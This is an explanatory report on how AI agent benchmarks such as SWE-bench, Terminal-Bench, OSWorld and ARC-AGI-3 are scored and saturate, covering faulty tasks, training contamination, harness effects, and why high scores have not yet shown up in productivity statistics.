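# Benchmark saturation and the economic impact of AI agents

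## What do agent benchmarks measure, and what would count as economic impact?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness, or scaffold. The harness gives the model a task and the current state of a computer, and the model responds with an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a mouse click. The harness carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Many benchmarks have saturated, but effects on productivity, employment and output have been harder to find and slower to appear.

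People who build benchmarks have noticed this mismatch. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who developed the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* with more than 250 industry experts, describe "a utility problem for AI" in which AI systems have mastered championship games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming but have had little effect on economic output. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI call much the same problem a "productivity paradox". Sun and colleagues think the problem is largely one of evaluation, because the field has lacked tests of long, economically valuable work, and they expect that an agent able to saturate such a test would be ready for industrial use. Hong and colleagues put more weight on the gap between a good score and work that an employer would accept.

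### One coding task, from issue to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, is a good example of how a benchmark is built. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers publish and discuss code. A user who finds a bug in an open-source project files an "issue", and a programmer who wants to fix it submits a "pull request" with the code change and often some new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

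One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and its text appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A user passed the expression (2*x)/(x-1) to a function called kernS and got an error, because the function used a variable named kern before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of the codebase from before the fix. Finding the right place to edit is much of the work, because SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines and the human fixes edit an average of about 33. An agent might search for kernS, open the file, run the user's example to reproduce the error, trace the path on which kern never gets a value, edit the code and run the example again. It then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

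The scoring program applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this example, such a test checks that kernS returns the right expression for the user's input. The other tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else (the median task has 51 of these). A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

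In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search algorithm picked some files and the model had to write its patch from those, so it was not working as an agent. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI had screened to remove faulty tasks, was 80.9%.

Part of any such rise comes from the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one. The effect is smaller among well-engineered systems. For such systems on Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for roughly three times as much of the spread in scores as the choice of harness. Still, a firm that runs the same model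 in a worse harness should expect worse results than the benchmark score suggests.

### Who grades, and what earns credit

Scoring by program is fast, cheap and repeatable, but flawed checks produce wrong scores. In one SWE-bench task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, even though three developers had vetted each task. The audit also found signs that models had been trained on some of the solutions, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. An agent can also fail a task by finding a better solution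 than the one the test checks for. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the task as written.

Many deliverables have no single right answer. A second language model can grade these, usually against a rubric (a list of things that good work must contain). This method can handle free text and open-ended work, but the verdicts vary from run to run and people have to calibrate them against human judgement. Sun and colleagues reject any task whose only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. When they can't avoid using a model, as with a video clip, they have it answer narrow yes-or-no questions and use ordinary code to add up the answers.

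Evaluators still check the other methods against human experts. Although experts are slow and expensive, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of professional and freelance work, rely on them.

The choice of grader affects which work gets into a benchmark. Agents' Last Exam would reject "design a game with monsters", because there is nothing to compare the result with, but would accept rebuilding an existing game, because a program can check the maps and characters against the original. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it tilts the sample towards jobs with a checkable answer, and plenty of paid work, like designing a new game, doesn't have one.

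The pass rate is the share of tasks that receive full credit, while the mean score is the average credit per task, including partial credit. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, which has 67 tasks, OpenAI's Codex harness running GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 64.7 and a pass rate of 38.1%. A simpler harness that Sun and colleagues wrote, running the same model, had a higher mean score (67.4) but a lower pass rate (32.8%), so the two measures can rank agents differently. Which one matters depends on what happens to a flawed result. Partial credit is worth something if a person can repair the result in two minutes, but very little if they have to redo the job. Hong and colleagues report that the best models met 65% of the rubric on their own staff tasks, but they count that as failure because an editor or manager would have sent the work back.

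Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run per task can mislead. Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, then

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k;
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, is *p*^k.

With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k about 42%. With ten attempts, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is below 6%. A programmer with a good set of tests can rely on pass@k, because the tests will pick out the attempt that worked, but an airline whose agent talks to customers cannot.

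These formulas assume the same *p* for every task, which is rarely true. An agent that always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, so a headline score does not distinguish it from an agent with a 75% chance on every task. But both measures stay at 75% however often it tries. It would be far easier to employ, since its users could learn which tasks to give it.

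### From a score to national output

For a benchmark result to turn into economic growth, several things have to happen in turn, and each has its own measure:

1. The system can do the task. (Benchmark score.)
2. It does the task reliably and at an acceptable cost. (Cost per accepted result.)
3. Firms put it to use. (Adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that use it.)
4. A worker or firm produces more. (Labour productivity.)
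5. National output rises by more than the added labour and equipment explain. (Total factor productivity.)

High benchmark scores may not lead to economic impact if the tasks are tidier than the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of those professions.

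Cost is the next obstacle, and pass rates don't include it. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, the cost per pass, meaning an agent's total spending divided by the number of tasks it fully passes, varies widely. Codex with GPT-5.5 spent $243 on the 67 tasks, or about $9.50 per pass. The Cursor harness with its Composer 2.5 model and Anthropic's Claude Code with the Fable 5 model had the same pass rate, 34.3%, but Cursor spent $23, about $1 per pass, while Claude Code spent $953, about $41 per pass. On the hardest tier, Codex spent $170 and passed no tasks.

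Those sums cover only the charge for running the model, but an employer also pays someone to find out which third of the results are good. Suppose that checking costs $15 per attempt, an invented but plausible figure for 15 minutes of professional time. Cost per accepted result is then the running cost plus the checking cost, divided by the share accepted, which comes to about $45 for Cursor and $85 for Claude Code. The difference between them shrinks from fortyfold to about twofold, and most of Cursor's cost is now human labour. A firm in that position would save much more from a higher pass rate or quicker checking than from a cheaper model.

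People and firms may not adopt agents even when the economics look good on paper. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* lists organisational inertia and the burden of checking among the reasons why time savings fail to spread. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that fast, reliable control of ordinary desktop software would bring in many new users, but cannot quantify "fast" or "reliable". Adoption rates are also a crude measure, because an accountant who has an agent tidy one paragraph and a firm that has rebuilt its billing around agents may each count as one adopter. Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task, as the accountant does.

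The share of a worker's hours that AI affects limits how much it can raise productivity. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a fifth of those hours, the same output takes 10% fewer hours, and output per hour rises by 11%. Even if AI made those tasks instantaneous, output per hour would rise by only 25%. If the worker spends the saved time on longer breaks that are still recorded as working hours, neither output nor recorded hours change, so measured productivity stays the same.

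Economists use two definitions of productivity, and the difference matters for AI. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by all measured inputs combined, including equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains them with three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with shovels, who dig a mile a day. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have equal combined inputs and equal TFP. Carlos has the same crew size and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half, so his TFP is 50% higher. The statistics don't show the reason, which may be better scheduling or training.

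For a whole economy, leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the relation is roughly

growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked).

An economy that builds many data centres can therefore raise output per hour the way Bob did, by buying a lot of equipment, with no gain in TFP. Workers do produce more per hour in that case, but the added equipment accounts for all of the improvement, so a claim that AI has made production more efficient needs the TFP figure as well.

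*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, separates the evidence on these last steps into "micro" studies of particular tasks and jobs and "macro" analyses of sectors and whole economies. A large micro effect can be nearly invisible in the macro data. If the 11% gain above went to workers who produce a tenth of national output, national labour productivity would see a one-time rise of about 1.1%. Spread over five years, that would be about 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

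In a 2026 paper for the think tank EIG, the economist Chad Syverson considers a lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. After a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. He calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented, since productivity grew nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

Before that boom, the economist Robert Solow famously complained in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (the blog Stand-Up Economist traced the quote to this source). Eight years later, US output per hour began to surge, which Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute mainly to the country's role in information technology. TFP growth also sped up, and Solow told an interviewer that computers had become visible in the statistics.

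## When is a benchmark saturated, and what makes it saturate?

A score near the top of a benchmark can mean that AI systems have mastered the task or that the test no longer works as a measure. Researchers use "saturated" for both cases. They also define the word in three ways, and a benchmark can be saturated under one definition but not another.

### Three definitions

One definition of saturation is based on human performance. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as saturated when the best models match people within the margin of error. This definition is simple but has proved unreliable. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the creators of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, thought solving it was beyond the methods of 2018. GLUE saturated within a year, and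 models soon topped the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE, despite plenty of evidence that they lacked a human command of language. Many benchmarks also have no reliable human baseline. Even where one exists, models that have passed it may still differ widely. If people average 70%, for example, the scores of models above that level can differ by up to 30 points.

A second definition uses a fixed ceiling, most simply a score threshold. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once more than half of the tested models exceed 80% accuracy. SNIPS, in which a model sorts smart-home commands into seven categories, meets this criterion because 32 of 41 models exceed 80%. But the result depends on which models are tested, and a benchmark can count as saturated while still clearly separating a model at 82% from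 one at 97%. For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rejects a raw threshold as a universal criterion.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) instead treat each benchmark as having its own inherent ceiling. The ceiling may be below 100%, because a model loses marks for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong. Hardly anyone knows where the ceiling is, and a plateau in scores doesn't prove that models have reached it. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories from vision and language benchmarks by shape. In 378 of them, scores rose and then levelled off, but in 241 they stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Anyone looking at one of those 241 before the jump could easily have mistaken the plateau for the ceiling.

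The third definition, the loss of power to separate the best models, comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 text benchmarks presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling. If they are indistinguishable but still score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may make it useful for comparing models again. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later ended.

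The difference matters to employers. Neither kind of benchmark helps them choose among the leading models. But if the benchmark is valid and saturated, any of those models will do the job, whereas if it has stagnated at 50%, none of them will do it reliably.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first half of their definition into a number that anyone can compute from a leaderboard. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce. For a test of *n* tasks and scores *s*₁ and *s*₅, written as fractions:

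1. Shrink the test to an effective size, n_eff = n^0.5.
2. Find the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error: SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / n_eff).
3. Combine the two into the standard error of the gap: SE_gap = √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²).
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE_gap.
5. Convert to an index between 0 and 1: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

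*S* is 1 when the two models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues label 0.9 and above "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything less "very low".

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 86%. The effective size is √500, or about 22.4 tasks, which gives standard errors of 6.3 and 7.3 percentage points for the two scores and a combined standard error of 9.7. Dividing the 4-point gap by 9.7 gives an *R* of 0.41, so *S* is about 0.84 and the benchmark is highly saturated. If the calculation uses all 500 tasks instead, the same scores give a combined standard error of about 2 points, so *R* rises to 1.95 and *S* falls to about 0.02, which is low saturation.

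Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size in their index so that the index does not depend too strongly on it. This is reasonable in part, because adding tasks does not average out every kind of noise. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that the choice of prompt and small differences in test procedure can matter as much as the gap between leading models, and these effects remain in a longer test. But counting 500 tasks as 22 is a convention, and it strongly affects the index. Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks, and the last column here recomputes their index with the full test size.

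| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *R* | *S* | *S* with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77, high | under 0.01, very low |
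| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55, moderate | under 0.01, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22, low | under 0.01, very low |

The five benchmarks stay in the same order, but all of them change bins. Judging by these five, the index is decent for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but unreliable for counting how many are saturated.

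The labels also do not fit well with the paper's own significance test, under which two models are statistically indistinguishable if *R* is below 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam has an *R* of 1.23, so its first and fifth models are indistinguishable by that test, yet the paper labels it "low saturation".

The formula also assumes independent errors, as if the two models had taken different tests. Because they attempt the same tasks, a small gap can be much stronger evidence of a real difference than the formula suggests. If the weaker model in the worked example solved nothing that the stronger one missed, the models differ on only the 20 tasks that make up the gap, and the gap is about 4.6 standard errors instead of 1.95 (using the full test size). This calculation requires more than the total scores on a leaderboard, which is an argument for publishing results task by task.

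*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a rival measure that does not depend on test size. It divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, then multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. This avoids the argument over n^0.5 but treats noise more crudely, since a single task on a 40-task test is worth 2.5 points, enough to pass the two-point threshold. The measure also includes every model on the list, so a few weak ones can make a benchmark seem to separate models well when the top five are tied.

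### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their benchmarks from 61 technical reports and model cards by the large AI developers. A team of 23 researchers then recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, size and authorship. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than 60 months old were, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past 24 months. The paper treats age as one of the two most consistent predictors, but the trend is not statistically significant, and it is modest given that the older group has had several more years to saturate. The 42.9% is arguably more striking, because it suggests that much of the saturation happens in the first two years. Confirming that would require following benchmarks' scores over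 time, and these figures are only a snapshot.

The other consistent predictor was size, as larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Some of this correlation comes from the formula itself, which includes *n*. If the 500-task benchmark in the example had 10,000 tasks and the same two scores, *S* would fall from 0.84 to 0.47, and its label would change from "high" to "moderate". A longer test can detect smaller differences, but the correlation isn't independent evidence of this.

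Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. The difference between expert-written and crowdsourced benchmarks is probably the most useful finding for benchmark designers, although the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues do not claim to have fully separated the effect of age from that of expert authorship.

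Several features thought to protect against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers (31) were about as saturated as those with closed formats such as multiple choice (28). The 14 benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for age.

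The most quoted of these null results concerns private test data, and the evidence for it is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (another passage in the paper counts eight). If keeping test data private halved the chance of saturation, from about 48% to 24%, one would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. The study found no benefit from private data, but it had too few private benchmarks to rule one out.

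The study also mostly covers question-answering. About four of the 60 benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, τ-bench (customer service with tools) and two versions of Terminal-Bench (work in a command line). The text-only rule excluded anything that requires an agent to look at a screen. On agent leaderboards, the gap between first and fifth place may also be partly due to differences between harnesses, which the index can't separate from differences between models.

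### Saturated or only stuck?

The index does not measure the second half of the definition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its top models score only about 79%, and the paper describes this as stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include both tests that models have nearly solved and tests on which the top models have stalled at similar scores.

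*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows how the mixture varies with the type of task. The paper combines the mathematics, coding and question-answering benchmarks from the same dataset with seven writing benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, showed the same pattern as the writing benchmarks.

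His explanation is that some tasks have a ceiling that no model can pass, because the prompt leaves out part of what determines a good answer. He defines the ceiling as the mutual information between the prompt and the desired output, divided by the entropy of the output. This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. The fraction is 1 for a formal proof but lower for a short story, since readers want different things. More context, such as a client's style guide, can raise the ceiling, but not all the way to 1, because some of the remaining uncertainty is a matter of taste.

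If he is right, benchmarks of subjective work will level off early however good the models become. Scores that bunch at 70% fit his theory, but they would also bunch there if models were temporarily stuck or if the graders were inconsistent.

### When saturation is good news, and when it isn't

Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neither good nor bad in itself. If a test is valid and the leading models all score near its true ceiling, they have mastered what it measures, and a buyer can choose the cheapest. MATH-500 looks like such a case, since its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. But the study's annotations list contamination, the presence of test material in training data, as a known issue for MATH-500.

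Models with equal scores can also differ in ability, and the differences can show in how they solve tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this on tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, using only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model compared the transcripts, the full records of how each model had worked, two at a time. When these comparisons were used to predict the newer models' performance on harder tasks, the squared error was 5.3 times lower than that of a weak baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. The method sometimes failed, notably by underestimating the first reasoning models of early 2025.

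Faulty tasks create a different problem, a false ceiling that makes agents look closer to the limit of their ability than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks and found that 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and required a particular implementation, as with get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For instance, one task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with a SymPy function called nthroot_mod. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other serious faults.

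About 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, only about three points above the leading score of 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these requires a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning stated that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. To test for memorization, OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three reproduced details of the original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including exact line numbers.

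Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting good repairs, while memory raises it by getting models through tasks they could not have solved from the description. A firm therefore can't use the 80.9% to work out how often an agent would fix bugs in its own private code. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the "worst case", because people then believe that a question about capability has been settled.

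Leaks of this kind are also a reason to keep test data private, regardless of what the 60-benchmark study found. The study's index measures whether the top models' scores are close together, and models that improve at the same pace will have similar scores on a private test too. Keeping the data private may therefore do little to extend a benchmark's life, but it may still make the scores more believable.

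OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model kept failing, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too lenient. Such tests turned up in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. If no agent could pass a broken task, the maximum pass rate would be about 70%, but the best reached 80.3%, so agents must have passed many broken tasks. Lenient tests partly explain this. The engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks identified tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

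## How quickly have agent benchmarks saturated?

Several well-known agent benchmarks went from low to nearly perfect scores in six months to two years. The exact time depends on the definition of saturation, and even more on the harness.

The table counts a benchmark as saturated once its best published score reaches 85%. The threshold is below 100% to allow for faulty tasks. It covers only the half of the definition of saturation that concerns closeness to the ceiling, because few leaderboards publish enough data to show whether the leading models still differ. The table lists successors below the benchmarks they replaced.

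| Benchmark | Released | Best score at or soon after release | Later best score | Months from release to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 95.5% (June 2026) | 20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% | 89.9% (September 2026), or 61.5% in a uniform harness | 12, or not yet |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, repaired as 2.1 | November 2025 | 64.9% | 91.9% (June 2026) | 7 |
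| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | 34.4% | 43.5% (summer 2026) | replaced after a month |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 53.9% | 67.2% (November 2026) | not yet |
| OSWorld, repaired as OSWorld-Verified | April 2024 | 12% | 85.4% (April 2026) | 24 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2026 | – | 44.3% (autumn 2026) | not yet |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 99.9% (September 2026), or 62.7% in the standard harness | 6, or not yet |

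With a threshold of 90%, OSWorld would no longer count as saturated, and SWE-bench Pro would miss by a tenth of a point.

### Software repair

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks. By February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores, the highest score was 80.9% and progress had slowed to about one percentage point a month. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from system cards, the technical documents Anthropic releases with its models.

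Scores have risen past the 80% plateau, but the new ones are hard to take at face value. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which means it failed about 23 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit implied that about 82 tasks were faulty, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 or so of those. It may have passed some by skilfully guessing what the hidden tests required. But OpenAI also found evidence that models had memorised some of the original fixes, so it would be unwise to read the last 15 points as progress in repairing software.

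The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to give a clearer signal. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI reports that the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By September 2026 it was 89.9%, set by Claude Opus 5.5. That score comes from Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, which took it from a list of developers' own results. The benchmark looks nearly saturated on that list, but far from saturated on Scale AI's leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness. The best score there was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The two lists cover different models, so the harness does not account for the whole 28-point gap.

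### Terminal work and desktop software

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks such as analysing data or configuring a network, went through five versions in 15 months. The first launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Days later, Claude 4 Opus set a record of 43.2%, which was the lowest score on that model's card (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.0 came out in November with 89 harder tasks, and *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent scored below 65% on them. By April 2026, the record on version 2.0 was 82.0% (Codesota, *Terminal-Bench 2*, 2026).

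In May the maintainers repaired 28 of the tasks and called the result version 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% a month later, and 91.9% in a mode that divides the work among several agents. Version 2.1 also comes close to meeting the other half of the definition. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which runs every model in the same harness, listed the top four models at between 85.0% and 87.6% on 1 October 2026, a difference of about two tasks. The best of them, Opus 5.5, cost $0.50 per task and the fourth, Fable 5.1, cost $3.07, so a buyer whose work resembled these tasks would have had little reason to pay for the more expensive model.

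However, similar scores on version 2.1 hid real differences between models. When the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0 in July, with 74 new tasks, Claude Fable 5 dropped from 83.8% to 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 75.7% to 14.3%, leaving Fable 5 with more than twice Luna's score.

Version 4.0 came out a month later, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from about 43% to 53.9% without any change to the model. The maintainers had given agents up to eight hours per task, with more memory and processing power, and had repaired a number of tasks. A reviewer of the benchmark explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents had been failing some tasks because they had too little time or computing resources to finish them. A chart that joined the two versions into one line would therefore give a false impression of rapid progress during that month.

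Terminal-Bench 4.0 is not yet saturated. In Artificial Analysis' independent tests (*Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*), the best score in November 2026 was 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.1%.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, took longer to saturate than Terminal-Bench 2.0. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows scores rising from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. In April, Mythos Preview scored 85.4% on a repaired version of the benchmark, well above the human level.

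OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer workflows, and its scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass rate on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, at 44.3%. With partial credit, and on the subset of tasks that work offline, its mean score is 70.2%. The 72.6% reported for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is also a mean score, not the share of workflows it completes.

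The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks do not fit the table, because an agent either takes over a network or fails to. A model first beat the institute's small test network in April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The eight months between the two results are therefore weak evidence of how soon agents could compromise a defended company network.

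### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to find out by experiment what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public not selected for puzzle skill, and people could solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. An agent's score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it needs, because the designers wanted to measure how efficiently it learns.

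When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July, while the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results in two harnesses.

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between requests, the model keeps the notes it chose to write but loses the hidden reasoning behind them. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Astra scored 62.7% in this harness, at a cost of about $26,000.

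The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with it, for about $19,000. Changing the harness made a bigger difference than changing the amount of reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 percentage points more than its best result in the standard harness. A plausible explanation is that a player builds an understanding of the rules over many turns, and written notes carry over only part of it.

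By the 85% rule, then, ARC-AGI-3 either saturated within six months or has not saturated at all.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison of models, and it now publishes both results. The adapter score is probably more useful to a firm that wants to know what Astra can do for it, since OpenAI's customers can use the same features. Measuring how quickly scores have risen requires the same harness throughout, which OpenAI's launch table apparently lacks. The table sets Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a footnote mentions changed settings for Astra alone. If the older models ran in the standard harness, as seems likely, the comparable rise is from 30.2% to 62.7%.

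The 32-point rise to 99.9% in six weeks is still remarkable, but without adapter scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't tell how much of it came from the new model. The adapter might have raised the older models' scores too, in which case the benchmark was closer to saturation in July than the leaderboard showed.

Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of how well agents can do paid work. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself does not regard saturation of the benchmark as proof of general intelligence.

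### How many months is a harness worth?

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but differences in harnesses also make scores on other benchmarks harder to compare. GPT-5.5 has at least four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic got about 81% using a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. The official leaderboard lists 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% with the maintainers' own harness.

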